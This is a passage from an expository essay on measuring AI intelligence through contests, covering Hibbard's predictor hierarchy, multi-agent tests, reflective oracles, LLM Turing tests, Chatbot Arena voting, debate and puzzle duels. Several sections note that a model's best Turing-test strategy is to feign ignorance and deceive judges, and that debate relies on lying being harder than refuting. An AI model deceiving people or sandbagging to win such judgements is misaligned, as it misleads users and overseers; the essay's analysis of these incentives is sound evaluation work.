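To get a single score, Alexander and Hibbard used *ordinal numbers*, which extend the whole numbers past infinity. The first infinite ordinal is ω. A standard scheme matches ω with the function *n*, ω² with *n*² and ω^ω with *n*ⁿ. A predictor therefore scores at least ω² if it beats every evader whose running time eventually stays below *n*².

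Real numbers can't score functions by how fast they grow if faster growth must always score higher and scores have no upper limit. If they could, we could pick functions *f*₀, *f*₁, *f*₂, … with scores above 0, 1, 2, and so on. The function *g*(*n*) = *f*₀(*n*) + … + *f*ₙ(*n*) eventually outgrows each of them, so its score would have to be higher than every whole number, and no real number is. Alexander and Hibbard suggest that real numbers may be inadequate for measuring intelligence in general. The argument requires an infinite series of increasingly capable agents, so it matters little for comparing the few that an evaluator has.

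A more practical problem is that no algorithm can calculate a predictor's level, or even tell in general which of two predictors has the higher level. The proof uses a predictor that guesses 1 until some chosen program halts, then switches to a much better strategy. This predictor ranks above one that always guesses 1 if and only if the program halts, and Alan Turing showed that no algorithm can decide for every program whether it halts.

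### One narrow skill and one odd defeat

*Turing Tests with Turing Machines*, by Hernández-Orallo, Insa-Cabrera and colleagues, including Hibbard, raised several objections to the hierarchy, one of which is that it tests only the skill of playing matching pennies. Alexander and Hibbard answer that an evaluator could order a general AI system to play as a predictor and measure the result. They accept that the system might be poor at matching pennies and brilliant at other things, and that an evaluator could equally order it to play chess and use its Elo rating. They still prefer matching pennies because prediction seems closely connected with intelligence, and because for any predictor there is another that beats all the same evaders and at least one more.

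A single defeat can also ruin an agent's score. If one predictor beats every evader up to level 1,000, and a second is identical except that it deliberately loses to one particular evader at level 1, the second scores 0, below an agent that has only reached level 1. Hernández-Orallo and colleagues think humans could be at level 0 by a similar argument.

The levels have to leave out evaders with a source of true randomness, because no predictor can learn to predict a coin toss. A predictor that tosses a coin has an exploitability of 0, but it also scores 0 because it never learns to predict any evader. Hibbard's measure thus measures only how well a predictor exploits its opponents, not how hard it is to exploit.

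The heavy dependence on computing resources is partly deliberate. Like Legg and Hutter, Hibbard thought it useful to measure whether an agent succeeds regardless of the resources it needs. But in this game, more computing power can make up for a crude method. The predictor in his proof just tries every program in turn and can reach any level given enough time.

### Turing tests between programs

*Turing Tests with Turing Machines* replaces all the participants in the human Turing test, including the judge, with programs. In the simplest version, a payoff table replaces the judge, and the program under test plays matching pennies against a reference program. The predictor has to imitate its opponent by making the same choice at the same moment. The game doesn't require language or background knowledge, so it avoids the human test's bias towards humans. The players' goals have to conflict,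 because if both programs were rewarded for matching bits, they could settle on 1 and would need no further skill.

Imitating a program well isn't always a sign of intelligence, since a long and pointless program may be harder to imitate than a clever one. Hernández-Orallo and colleagues therefore describe a version with three programs, in which the reference program has a task that requires intelligence. An interrogator outputs strings of bits, the reference program must predict them, and the program under test must give the same answers as the reference program.

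The interrogator earns points when the reference program predicts it well and when the other two programs give different answers. If only good prediction earned points, the interrogator would ask trivial questions that both programs could answer. If only different answers earned points, it could ask questions so hard that the reference program would guess at random, and nobody can reliably imitate random guesses. The researchers don't settle how to balance the two.

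Even in the two-program game, the results may not fit any ranking. Consider three programs, described here by how they play as predictors:

- Constant always chooses 1.
- Follower starts with 0, then keeps repeating the opponent's first bit.
- Contrarian starts with 0, then keeps choosing the reverse of the opponent's first bit.

As evaders, they choose the opposite bits. If every pair plays a long match in each role, Follower beats Constant and Constant beats Contrarian, but Follower and Contrarian draw.

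Hernández-Orallo and colleagues conclude that average results are more meaningful than a hierarchy. But an average over all programs needs weights. If simpler opponents weigh more, as in Legg and Hutter's measure, a program can get a high score by beating very simple opponents while losing to all the others. The researchers therefore propose starting with weights based on simplicity and repeatedly shifting them towards the programs that do well:

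new weight ∝ *r* × old weight + (1 − *r*) × average score,

where *r* controls how slowly the weights change. Suppose there are three programs, A, B and C. C wins every round against A and B, B wins every round against A, and copies of the same program split their rounds evenly. A program's score is the share of rounds it wins against opponents drawn using the current weights, and *r* is 0.5.

| | A | B | C |
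|---|---|---|---|
| Initial weight | 60% | 30% | 10% |
| After one update | 30% | 35% | 35% |
| After two updates | 18% | 34% | 48% |

The average opponent gets stronger without anyone choosing a human or a particular program as the standard. The researchers admit that the full calculation seems intractable, and suggest Elo ratings as a practical substitute. But those ratings would depend on which programs the evaluator had sampled, which is the problem the definition was supposed to avoid.

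### The Darwin–Wallace distribution

Hernández-Orallo, Dowe and colleagues (2011), in *On more realistic environment distributions for defining, evaluating and developing intelligence*, had already proposed something similar for environments of every kind. They objected that under Legg and Hutter's weights, a randomly generated environment almost never contains another agent. *Turing Tests with Turing Machines* notes that over 99% of the weight can go to environments with programs shorter than 8 bits. The 2011 paper says that using such weights might be like evaluating agents for life on Mars. It also cites research in which chimpanzees and young children did about equally well on problems about space, quantity and cause, while the children did better on social problems.

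They named their alternative the *Darwin–Wallace distribution*, after Charles Darwin and Alfred Russel Wallace, who both discovered natural selection. It gives a probability to every combination of an environment and the agents in it. The original definition counts individual time steps. Insa-Cabrera, Benacloch-Ayuso and Hernández-Orallo (2018), in *On the influence of intelligence in (social) intelligence testing environments*, restate it as a series of generations:

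1. In generation 0, an environment μ has probability 2^(−K(μ)), and each of its *m* agents has probability 2^(−K(π)), where π is the agent's policy. Most of the agents are therefore trivial.
2. The agents interact and collect rewards between −1 and 1.
3. Some agents die, and those with low average rewards are more likely to. New agents drawn from the previous generation's distribution replace them.
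4. There is a small chance, *c*, that a new environment replaces the old one while the agents stay.
5. The resulting probabilities for agents define the next generation, and the process repeats.

An agent with average reward R dies at each step with probability

d(R) = δ(1 − R)/2 + ε.

Suppose δ is 0.1 and ε is 0.01. An agent that always gets the maximum reward has a 1% chance of dying at each step, and one that always gets the minimum has an 11% chance. The first has a 61% chance of surviving 50 steps, and the second has a 0.3% chance. Later generations should therefore contain more agents that cope well with the other agents around them.

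This setup is meant to isolate the ability to deal with other agents. All the agents have the same possible actions and observations, so none can survive by having a better body. Replacing the environment removes any advantage from specialising in one. The process has no reproduction, inheritance or mutation. An agent's chance of dying depends on its own reward and not on its rank, so it gains nothing directly from spite, unlike the firms in Schaffer's model.

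The researchers list many problems with their own proposal. Nobody can compute the distribution exactly, and versions based on computable measures of complexity would take far too long. An agent whose shortest program has 1,000 bits, for example, would initially turn up about once in 2¹⁰⁰⁰ draws. The definition also does not specify the number of agents, the number of generations, the chances of death and replacement, or the reference machines, so it is an infinite family of definitions. A highly intelligent agent might do worse than a simpler one in an early generation, when most of the other agents are trivial. The results also depend on whether agents compete for limited rewards or can share them.

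As an alternative, Hernández-Orallo, Dowe and colleagues suggest selecting the agents deliberately. An evaluator would test existing programs together, keep the ones that did well, and use them as the other agents in the next, harder test. This is feasible, but the results would again depend on which programs were available at the start.

### What happens when a test includes other agents

Insa-Cabrera and colleagues tested how much the other agents matter. Earlier tests of single agents had given humans about the same scores as fairly simple learning programs, possibly because the tests lacked social situations.

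Each test environment had nine connected cells. An agent called Good moved around in a repeating pattern and left positive rewards behind it, while another called Evil left negative ones. A reward halved at every step until an agent entered the cell and took it, and agents in the same cell shared it. Good and Evil hardly reacted to anyone, so the researchers did not count them as real company. The experiments used six agents:

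- Oracle could foresee where Good would go next.
- Follower moved to Good's cell if it was next door, and otherwise moved at random while avoiding Evil.
- Random chose its moves at random.
- Q-learning, SARSA and QV-learning were standard algorithms that learn the value of actions from experience.

When each agent was alone with Good and Evil, Follower averaged slightly over 0.5 and Random averaged 0. The three learners improved slowly and came close to Follower after 10,000 steps. When all six agents competed in the same environment, the learners did no better than Random.

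The learners still scored less than 0.02 after 10,000 steps when the researchers removed both Oracle and Follower, so the low scores were not simply a result of those two taking all the rewards. Q-learning and SARSA got close to 0.2, and QV-learning to about 0.1, only after the researchers also removed Random and made the test ten times as long.

The researchers' explanation is that other agents multiply the number of situations a learner has to tell apart. These learners kept a separate entry for each situation. Counting only positions, there are 648 ways to place one learner, Good and Evil in the nine cells, since Good and Evil never share a cell. Adding five more agents raises this to about 38 million, whether those agents are clever or move at random.

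When the agents cooperated, each receiving the average of everyone's rewards, the learners found it harder to work out which of their own actions had helped. They did worse than when they were competing if Random was present, but eventually did slightly better without it, with SARSA benefiting most. When a team of two Q-learning agents competed against a team of two SARSA agents, the teams did about equally well, but in each team one member averaged about 0.13 and the other almost zero.

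These results suggest that a low score on a social test in a crowded environment may reflect a program's inability to cope with a large number of situations rather than a lack of social intelligence. The results may not apply to learners that generalise between similar situations, because Insa-Cabrera and colleagues didn't test any. They expected humans to still manage in these environments, and thought that adding even a few simple agents might therefore reveal the gap between humans and learning programs that earlier tests had missed.

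In *Definition and properties to assess multi-agent environments as social intelligence tests*, Insa-Cabrera and Hernández-Orallo (2018) define social intelligence as expected performance across a range of environments that contain other agents, though they accept that the presence of other agents alone doesn't make a test social. They call social intelligence relative because the evaluator must specify the other agents. Those agents' roles matter as well as their ability, since a highly intelligent agent makes a task easier as an ally and harder as an enemy. The definition also separates social intelligence from sociability, so a friendly and generous agent that earns little reward does not count as socially intelligent.

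### Rivals as capable as oneself

Measures based on expected reward have a deeper problem with opponents. AIXI, which gets the highest possible score on Legg and Hutter's measure, assumes that a program can compute its environment. No program can compute AIXI itself, so its hypotheses don't include an environment that contains an equally capable rival, such as a second AIXI.

Game theorists had encountered a general form of this problem. An agent's beliefs contain a *grain of truth* if they give positive probability to the policies that the other players are following. In 1993, Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer proved that play in an infinitely repeated game approaches a Nash equilibrium if every player's beliefs contain a grain of truth and every player responds as well as possible to its beliefs. It is hard to find a large set of policies that also contains the best responses to beliefs about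 which of those policies the other players are following.

*A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein, 2016) gives an example from the repeated prisoner's dilemma. Suppose each player believes the other will cooperate until some unknown round, or until someone defects, and then defect forever. The best response to any such belief is a policy of the same kind. This is no longer true if the players also consider tit for tat possible. A player might then do best by returning to cooperation after a defection, which none of the original policies does.

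Simulation doesn't solve the problem either. If each player runs the other's program to see what it will do, the first simulates the second simulating the first, and so on, and neither finishes.

Leike and colleagues' solution uses a *reflective oracle*, a hypothetical device that programs can query. A query specifies a program and a probability *p*, and the oracle returns whether that program outputs 1 with a probability greater than *p*. The answer must be correct if the true probability is above or below *p*, but it may be random if the probability is exactly *p*. The program specified in the query can use the same oracle, and can even be the program making the query.

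A program could ask the oracle whether the program itself will output 1 with probability above 1/2, then output 0 if the answer is yes and 1 if the answer is no. Any definite answer would be wrong. The oracle can avoid this paradox by answering yes half the time, because the program then outputs 1 with probability exactly 1/2, the only case where a random answer is allowed.

An agent can use the oracle to choose between two actions, *a* and *b*. It describes a program that outputs 1 with probability

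(V(*a*) − V(*b*) + 1)/2,

where V is the expected reward after each action, on a scale from 0 to 1. If *a* is worth 0.7 and *b* is worth 0.4, the probability is 0.65. The agent asks whether it is above 1/2, gets the answer yes and chooses *a*. If the actions are equally good, the oracle may answer at random, and either choice is optimal.

With a reflective oracle, programs can compute all the ordinary computable policies, as well as the best responses to beliefs about the whole set of policies computable with the oracle. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* states that agents like AIXI can therefore each have a grain of truth, even when their environments contain other agents of equal power. No program can compute a reflective oracle exactly, but an algorithm can approximate one more and more closely, although it can't compute how close it has come.

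A grain of truth is not enough for agents to learn to play well if they don't know what game they are playing. Leike and colleagues describe two agents playing matching pennies with the dogmatic beliefs discussed earlier, so each believes that any departure from a certain policy will probably end all reward forever. One agent wins when their choices match. It repeats the sequence *a*, *a*, *b* while the other always plays *a*, so it wins two-thirds of the rounds. Either could win every round by changing its play, but their beliefs keep them from experimenting. If the agents instead explore by Thompson sampling, the probability that each is playing close to a best response approaches 1 in any computable game.

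In *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games*, Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues (2025), including Leike and Taylor, found a gap in the 2016 paper. It had concentrated on unknown games and had not correctly formulated and proved a full solution to Kalai and Lehrer's original problem, in which the players know the game. Wyeth and colleagues supply that proof, extend reflective oracles to more than two possible outputs, and construct an agent that predicts its own behaviour instead of planning ahead. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* proposes another framework for learning among several agents.

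Evaluators can therefore define a set of environments that includes rivals as capable as the ideal agent, but they still have to decide how much weight to give those rivals. One of the priors that Leike and colleagues suggest gives more weight to environments with shorter programs, so a measure based on it would depend mostly on very simple environments. Contests between ideal agents also wouldn't always be informative. At equilibrium in matching pennies, each would win half the rounds, but a player who chose by flipping a coin would do just as well against either of them.

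## Contests held in conversation

Unlike chess, a conversation has no rules that determine who has won, so somebody has to judge it. The judge becomes part of the players' environment, and a player can win by exploiting mistakes the judge tends to make. How far a player can do this depends on what the judge has to decide.

### Passing for human

In 1950, Alan Turing proposed replacing the question of whether machines can think with a game for three players. An interrogator exchanges typed messages with a man and a woman and tries to work out which is which. The man tries to mislead the interrogator, and the woman tries to help. A machine then takes the man's part, and the test is whether the interrogator is wrong as often as before. Turing's standard is relative, because the machine has to deceive interrogators about as well as a man posing as a woman does.

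Most later tests use a simpler standard, in which a machine passes if interrogators mistake it for the human at least half the time. Jones and Bergen (2026), in *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test*, gave each interrogator five minutes to chat with a person and a program side by side. Both tried to convince the interrogator that they were human. The researchers gave every language model a short instruction to do this and some background about the game. For some, they added the persona of a young, introverted person who knows internet culture and uses slang. They also included ELIZA, a simple rule-based chatbot from the 1960s. The table shows how often interrogators chose each program as the human, over 1,023 games.

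| Program | Undergraduates | Online workers | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 with persona | 69% | 76% | 73% |
| Llama 3.1 with persona | 45% | 65% | 56% |
| Llama 3.1 | 26% | 47% | 38% |
| GPT-4.5 | 28% | 42% | 36% |
| ELIZA | 18% | 27% | 23% |
| GPT-4o | 17% | 25% | 21% |

The persona doubled GPT-4.5's win rate, and without it GPT-4.5 did not do significantly better than ELIZA. A paragraph about slang can't have doubled the model's intelligence, so the win rate must measure something narrower than that. Jones called it "relatively easy" to prompt models to pass, according to UC San Diego's *AI can seem more human than real humans*. Win rates also depended on the interrogators. Llama with the persona won most of its games against online workers but slightly less than half against undergraduates.

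Interrogators who couldn't tell the program from a human would choose the program half the time, so a win rate of 73% doesn't show that the two were indistinguishable. These interrogators picked up on a difference but misread it, and anyone who reversed their verdicts would have been right 73% of the time.

The interrogators made small talk in 61% of games and tested knowledge or reasoning in 12%, so they mostly weren't testing for intelligence. They most often cited the witness's writing style as the reason for their verdict. Their verdicts were among the most accurate when they were based on which witness didn't know something. A program can therefore lose by answering a hard question correctly, and its best response is to pretend not to know the answer.

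Jones and Bergen repeated the test with 396 games of fifteen minutes instead of five. GPT-5 replaced GPT-4.5, which OpenAI had withdrawn. With the persona, GPT-5 won 59% of its games and Llama won 56%, based on the interrogators' accuracy reported in *A Rigorous Turing Test* (Temtsin, Kaber and colleagues, 2025). Llama had won 65% against online workers in the shorter games, so the extra time may have helped interrogators a little, but both models still passed.

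Temtsin and colleagues also ran a test, which followed Turing's instructions more closely. They played each of his two games 37 times, with no time limit. Interrogators could tell the man from the woman in only 16 games but identified the computer in 36, so the model, GPT-4-Turbo, failed by a wide margin. Temtsin and colleagues suspect that models passed in other studies because of time limits. That seems unlikely to be the main reason, because game length didn't predict accuracy in their own data, and models still passed in the fifteen-minute games. Temtsin and colleagues used an older model, and their prompt told it to write in formal language, which is nearly the opposite of the persona that worked for Jones and Bergen.

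More recent tests have also had mixed results. *Cultural Competence in Context* (2026) reports a test in Finnish, a language the researchers expected the model to struggle with. Judges were right in 17 of 36 games, wrong in 16 and undecided in 3. The model passed, but the sample is too small to rule out judges being right two-thirds of the time in the long run. People did better in group chats, where *Book your room in the Turing Hotel!* (2026) found them 72% accurate. The programs were recognisable partly because their messages were more than three times as long as people's.

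### Ordering agents by who can tell whom apart

The Turing test only compares machines with humans. Mitropolsky (2026), in *What is Intelligence?*, generalises it to any two kinds of agent, A and B. An agent of type B talks to a partner, which is equally likely to be another B or an A pretending to be a B, and then guesses which it was. A counts as at least as intelligent as B if B guesses correctly with probability at most 1/2 + ε, for some small ε. A is strictly more intelligent if A can also recognise a B that is pretending to be an A.

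The reasoning is that if B can't tell A from another B, then A can do everything B can do, at least as far as B can judge. Mitropolsky also argues that the test can't become outdated. Most benchmarks get easier once their questions appear in training data, but models that learn about this test should get better at questioning as well as at imitating.

This definition doesn't guarantee that any two agents are comparable, although Mitropolsky says they are. If each type has its own secret password, known to all its copies, each can unmask the other by asking for the password, so neither ranks at least as high as the other. The Southampton programs in the prisoner's dilemma tournament recognised each other similarly. Remembering a password takes no intelligence, but an agent that didn't know it could not rank above the password's owner, however clever that agent was.

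The definition also doesn't guarantee a consistent order. Take three programs:

- C asks its partner for a password and guesses "another C" if the answer is right.
- B knows C's password, but decides its own guesses by tossing a coin.
- A doesn't know the password.

B is right only half the time when it tries to tell A from another B, so A ranks at least as high as B. C can't tell B from another C, so B ranks at least as high as C. But C recognises A every time, so A does not rank at least as high as C. The ranking is not transitive because B is good at imitating others but can't tell them apart.

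Mitropolsky proves that the order is consistent for a class of agents that meet two conditions, in a version of the test where the judge can consult a fresh copy of itself. Each judge must sometimes ask its partner to imitate any other agent in the class, and an agent's imitation must not depend on earlier conversation. Suppose A can pass as B, and B can pass as C. When B asks its partner to imitate C, A has to respond just as B would. If C could detect a difference between the two imitations, B could detect it too, by asking a copy of itself to play C and showing it both imitations. So A can also pass as C. The coin-tossing program breaks the first condition, and current language models probably break the second, since their answers usually depend on the whole conversation. Mitropolsky's experiments on real models were still to come when he published the proposal.

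Other experiments have tested whether telling agents apart requires a more intelligent agent. *Inverse Turing Bench* (Hager, Rathi and colleagues, 2026) had programs read 557 pairs of conversations from Jones and Bergen's five-minute games and decide which conversation in each pair was between two humans. The table gives the results for three kinds of judge, including the original interrogators.

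| Judge | All pairs | AI without persona | AI with persona |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 78% | 96% | 59% |
| GPT-5.5 | 76% | 93% | 58% |
| Human interrogators | 55% | 69% | 40% |

GPTZero, a commercial detector that relies on statistical patterns in text, beat them all with 89%, but that doesn't make it more intelligent than GPT-5.5. It was right only 59% of the time when the program was ELIZA, whose crude replies don't resemble a language model's, while Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5 identified ELIZA every time. Stronger language models were usually better judges than weaker ones, but Claude Sonnet 4.6 fell from 63% to 58% when it reasoned at the highest setting. The best language models may also have had an advantage because they were newer than the programs they were judging and could have seen similar text in training.

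The results reverse in other settings. *Human or Machine?* (2026) reports that in a test with spoken dialogue, human judges were 73% accurate and nine AI models averaged 45%. AI judges also did worse than people in the group chats of *Book your room in the Turing Hotel!* Telling agents apart seems to depend on knowing what to look for in a particular medium, and a narrow program can encode that knowledge.

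### What a vote measures

On Chatbot Arena, a visitor types a request, reads answers from two anonymous models and votes for the better one. The site uses the Bradley–Terry model to turn the votes into ratings. As Henniger and Poesia (2026) note in *The Token Games*, people both write the requests and judge the answers. A model's rating therefore predicts how often visitors will prefer its answers when they choose the requests. If a visitor wants help with an email and can recognise a good one, the vote measures success at the visitor's goal fairly directly.

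Voting on models' answers measures intelligence less well when voters can't check the answers. Suppose one model answers a tax question correctly but curtly, and another gives a wrong answer that is confident and neatly laid out. If 20% of voters know the answer, they all choose the correct one. If the other 80% go by presentation and favour the neat answer by 70 to 30, the correct answer loses with 20% + 24% = 44% of the vote. Over many such questions, the model giving wrong answers would be rated about 42 Elo points higher.

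Voters also tend to prefer longer answers. In 2024, Chatbot Arena's operators began to correct for this by adding differences in length and in formatting, such as headings and lists, to the model that predicts each vote. If voters choose the longer of two equally good answers 60% of the time, the correction attributes about 70 rating points to length and removes them. It removes too much when the longer answer wins because it contains something useful.

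Developers can still choose which results to publish, even when ratings are corrected for length. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh et al., 2025) reported that a few large companies had tested many private versions of their models on Chatbot Arena before publishing a score for one. Meta tested 27 before it released Llama 4. If 27 versions are equally good and each rating has a standard error of 15 points, the highest rating will be about 30 points too high on average, by chance alone. The site's operators disputed the paper's simulations and replied that any developer was welcome to submit more models. If the versions differ in quality, testing many of them helps to find a better one, but its score will still be inflated until the site measures it again with new votes.

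Private testing also lets a developer learn what voters like. In April 2025, an experimental version of Llama 4 that Meta had tuned for conversation reached second place. The version Meta released to the public ranked about thirty places lower.

Lv, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Emotional intelligence in large language models is fragmented*, compared the two kinds of success directly in nine models. The models answered questions for which experts had set the correct answers, such as naming the emotion hidden behind a polite remark. They also replied to people describing a problem. Another model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, compared these replies in pairs using criteria written by psychologists, and its judgements produced the ratings.

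The judge graded each win from one to five and marked down long replies so that they would not win by length. A winning reply of under 300 English words kept its grade, and one of 300 to 480 words lost a level. A reply of more than 480 words could win only if its content was much better. Chatbot Arena's correction uses the votes to estimate how much length sways people, whereas this fixed rule is based on a view of how much a distressed person wants to read. The rule is simple and transparent, but a developer could satisfy it by training a model to keep its replies just under 300 words.

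GPT-5 had the second-highest accuracy on the English questions, 54%, but came eighth in the ratings for its replies. Kimi K2 was sixth on the questions with 47% and first in the ratings. GPT-5 tended to offer several solutions to choose from, while other models responded to the particular hurt the person had described. It came second in the part of the contest about coping strategies, which called for advice.

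This could mean that recognising emotions and responding well to them are separate abilities, as Lv and colleagues conclude, or that Kimi K2 was better at what this judge had been told to reward. The researchers checked the judge against three psychologists. Its agreement with them on how natural a reply sounded was 0.57, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The other models they tried as judges scored 0.33 to 0.43. Even the best judge was therefore a rough substitute for the psychologists, who were themselves standing in for the people who needed support.

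### Winning a debate and being right

In 2018, Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed debate as a way for people to supervise AI systems that know more than they do. Two systems argue for different answers to a question, and a human judge decides which one wins. The game is zero-sum, so each side gains by exposing the other's mistakes. Suppose the evidence is a 1,000-page report. The judge can't read it all, but if one side misdescribes it, the other can point to the page that proves it wrong, and the judge has to read only that page. The proposal depends on the hope that lying convincingly is harder than refuting a lie.

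In a small experiment, Irving and colleagues had a simple image classifier judge which digit a picture showed from only six pixels. The classifier was right 59% of the time when the pixels were random, and 89% of the time when an honest and a dishonest debater took turns revealing them.

A debater's win rate doesn't show whether debate helps the judge. Suppose Ann is a better debater than her opponent, and a coin toss decides which of them defends the truth.

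| | Ann wins when defending the truth | Ann wins when defending a falsehood | Ann's win rate | Judge is right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Persuasion works equally well for both sides | 80% | 80% | 80% | 50% |
| The truth is easier to defend | 90% | 60% | 75% | 65% |

In the first case, Ann wins more often, but the judge's verdicts are no more accurate than a coin toss. Her record is evidence of skill at persuasion in both cases, but the verdicts give information about the question only in the second.

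In 2024, Akbir Khan and colleagues had language models debate questions about a story that the judge couldn't read. Human judges chose the right answer 88% of the time after a debate, compared with 60% without one, and weaker language models acting as judges improved from 48% to 76%. When the researchers made the debaters more persuasive, the judges became more accurate, as one would expect if the truth is easier to defend. However, these debaters could quote the story, so a false claim was often easy to expose. On questions that no short quotation can settle, persuasion might help both sides equally.

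### Puzzles that a computer can check

Mathematicians in sixteenth-century Italy built their reputations in public duels, in which each set problems for the other. Spectators could check the solutions without understanding the reasoning. Henniger and Poesia revived this format for language models. In their version, each puzzle is a short program that accepts or rejects any proposed solution. For example, it might accept only a number greater than 1 that divides a given 40-digit number.

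In each round, one model proposes a puzzle and its own solution. If that solution fails the check, the opponent gets a point. If it passes, the opponent tries to solve the puzzle. The proposer gets a point if the opponent fails, and nobody scores if the opponent succeeds. The models swap roles every round for 14 rounds, and both can see how earlier rounds went. Henniger and Poesia ran 918 duels among 18 models for about $2,400 and computed Elo ratings from the results. The table shows six of the models.

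| Model | Rating | Valid puzzles solved | Rounds won as proposer | Own solution wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 1746 | 99% | 60% | 6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 1445 | 98% | 38% | 10% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 1337 | 88% | 29% | 4% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 1000 | 70% | 2% | 3% |
| GPT-5.5, low effort | 739 | 89% | 10% | 66% |
| GPT-4o | 135 | 21% | 0% | 75% |

GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 were almost equally good at solving puzzles, so the 301-point gap between them comes mainly from the puzzles they set. Setting a good puzzle was much harder than solving one. Across all models, proposers failed to score in 84% of rounds, usually because the puzzle was too easy.

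The ratings were also stable. Henniger and Poesia repeated every pairing three times, and the resulting rankings had a correlation of 0.95. The rankings also agreed fairly well with benchmarks written by people, with correlations from 0.69 to 0.84.

Even when the judge can't be corrupted, the better solver doesn't always win. At low effort, GPT-5.5 solved far more puzzles than Claude Haiku 4.5 but rated 261 points lower, because it kept losing points by proposing puzzles it had solved incorrectly. Haiku set easy puzzles, solved them correctly and relied on its opponents' mistakes to win. This caution helps in a duel, but the solving rate is a better measure of which model can solve harder problems.

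The checking program accepts any solution that works, including ones the proposer didn't intend. For example, DeepSeek V3.2 set an encryption puzzle whose intended solution was a 12-digit number, and GPT-5.5 found that 1 also passed. This contest therefore allows at least some of the creative shortcuts that Yudkowsky had in mind.

A proposer can also win a round without showing any deeper understanding. It could choose a secret, scramble it with a function that is easy to compute but almost impossible to reverse, like those websites use to store passwords, and challenge the opponent to recover it. The strongest proposers did favour puzzles of this general kind. About half of GPT-5.4's puzzles involved scrambling functions, and about half of GPT-5.5's involved cryptography. When GPT-5.4 attempted its own valid puzzles again without its notes, it solved only 83% of them, and neither it nor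 its opponent solved 15%. Henniger and Poesia take such cases as a sign of genuine difficulty, but some may have depended on a secret that only the proposer had.

Of the contests in this section, these duels still come closest to rewarding achievement alone, because a solution cannot pass the check just by sounding right. Debate comes next when one side can prove the other wrong with evidence the judge can check. When neither side can, it becomes a contest of persuasion. Votes reward the qualities voters can recognise in an answer, which may be most of what matters in an email but very little of what matters in a reply to a tax question. The only task in the Turing test is to fool the judge, so a pass is good evidence that a program can deceive people in conversation but much weaker evidence of any other ability.

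## How far success in games indicates general ability

A contest with perfectly fair scoring, such as a duel over checkable puzzles, still tests only one kind of skill. AI researchers used to argue that serious progress in chess would produce methods useful for real-world problems. *Measuring Intelligence through Games* (Schaul, Togelius and Schmidhuber, 2011) rejects this argument in retrospect. It argues that games could still measure general intelligence if a player has to face a broad selection of games it has never seen.

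### Sampling games instead of choosing them

Schaul and colleagues wanted a practical version of universal intelligence, Legg and Hutter's weighted average over all computable environments. They replaced the environments with games and the infinite sum with the agent's average score on a random sample. To draw the sample, the tester generates random strings in a *game description language*, a notation in which every valid string specifies a playable game. Games that have short descriptions and run quickly turn up more often. The tester can stop at any point, and the estimate becomes more accurate with each game.

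The agent gets a fixed amount of time for each game and decides when to stop practising and start playing for a score. It can't switch back, and only its average score after the switch counts. Without a practice phase, an agent would lose points for exploring. If the tester measured improvement instead, an agent could get a high score by playing badly on purpose at first.

For games with an opponent, Schaul and colleagues suggest two methods. The tester can build a fixed opponent such as Deep Blue into the game, and add the length and running time of the opponent's program to the game's complexity. This gives an absolute measure. Alternatively, the agents can play each other for an Elo rating, which Schaul and colleagues call a relative measure. They think the rating may describe an agent's abilities more richly but is "not quite as objective".

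One objection is that most randomly generated games will be trivial or impossible. Schaul and colleagues reply that such games don't affect the ranking, because every reasonable agent gets the same score on them. That is correct, but these games make the test less efficient. If 95 of 100 sampled games are trivial or impossible, only the other five affect the ranking.

The choice of language for describing games is a bigger problem. Noughts and crosses takes two pages to define in the language of Stanford's General Game Playing Competition, but six lines in Ludi, a language specialised for board games. Since every extra bit in a game's description halves its weight, the choice of language can distort the sample as much as the choice of reference machine can distort universal intelligence. Schaul and colleagues accept some bias and propose several competitions, each with its own language.

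Another way to get a varied sample is to use games that people have already made. Ying, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *AI GameStore*, argue for testing AI on "all conceivable human games", weighted by how likely people are to create and spread them. They started with 7,500 games from the Apple App Store and Steam, and looked for popular, highly rated ones that a player could try within a few minutes. A language model then wrote simplified versions of 100 of them, which people tested and corrected. Each game took about half an hour to make, so the researchers can keep adding new ones. They keep 90% of the games private to make it harder for developers to train on them.

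In the first test, 106 people each played ten of the 100 games for two minutes per game. Seven language models that can read images played all of them. The software paused the game every second while a model chose its next actions, so a model lost no playing time by thinking slowly. The best model scored 8.5% of the human median.

That figure depends partly on how Ying and colleagues averaged the scores. They set the human median for each game at 100, raised any score below 1 to 1, and took the geometric mean, which gives very low scores a lot of weight. A model that scored 30 on two-thirds of the games and 1 on the rest would get 9.7, although its ordinary average would be 20.3. If the minimum were 0.1, the same model could get as little as 4.5. The scores on individual games are more informative than the average. The models made almost no progress on 30–40% of the games and reached 10–30%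 of the human median on most of the others. They did worst on games that required memory, planning or working out unfamiliar rules.

All seven models date from 2025. By November 2026, GPT-5.2, one of the three strongest, ranked 24th of 39 on another set of games, so current models may do much better than these seven.

### Kaggle Game Arena

That other set of games is Game Arena, a platform run by Kaggle and Google DeepMind. Plomecka, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Schedule, Rank, Profile*, describe how it works and report results up to November 2026 for 39 models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI. The models play ten games:

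- Chess, checkers, Four in a Row and Dots and Boxes.
- Lines of Action, in which each player tries to bring all their pieces together into one connected group.
- Dark Hex, in which players try to connect two sides of a board without seeing each other's stones.
- Poker, in matches of 100 hands.
- Bargaining over a set of items.
- Word Association, a team game of giving and interpreting one-word clues.
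- Coin Game, in which two copies of a model collect coins together without communicating.

Schaul and colleagues proposed sampling games, whereas these were selected, and several are very well known. Plomecka and colleagues asked 15 AI researchers to rate what each game demands, to check that the set covers planning, spatial reasoning, hidden information, social reasoning and language.

The models played 147,015 matches out of a maximum of 384,200, because the software stops scheduling matches between two models once the results are enough to identify the better one with confidence. The overall rating is an Elo rating fitted to all ten games at once. To stop the most-played games from dominating, each match is weighted in inverse proportion to the number of matches in its game. The models played 29,932 poker matches and 8,838 chess matches, so each chess match counts about 3.4 times as much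 as a poker match.

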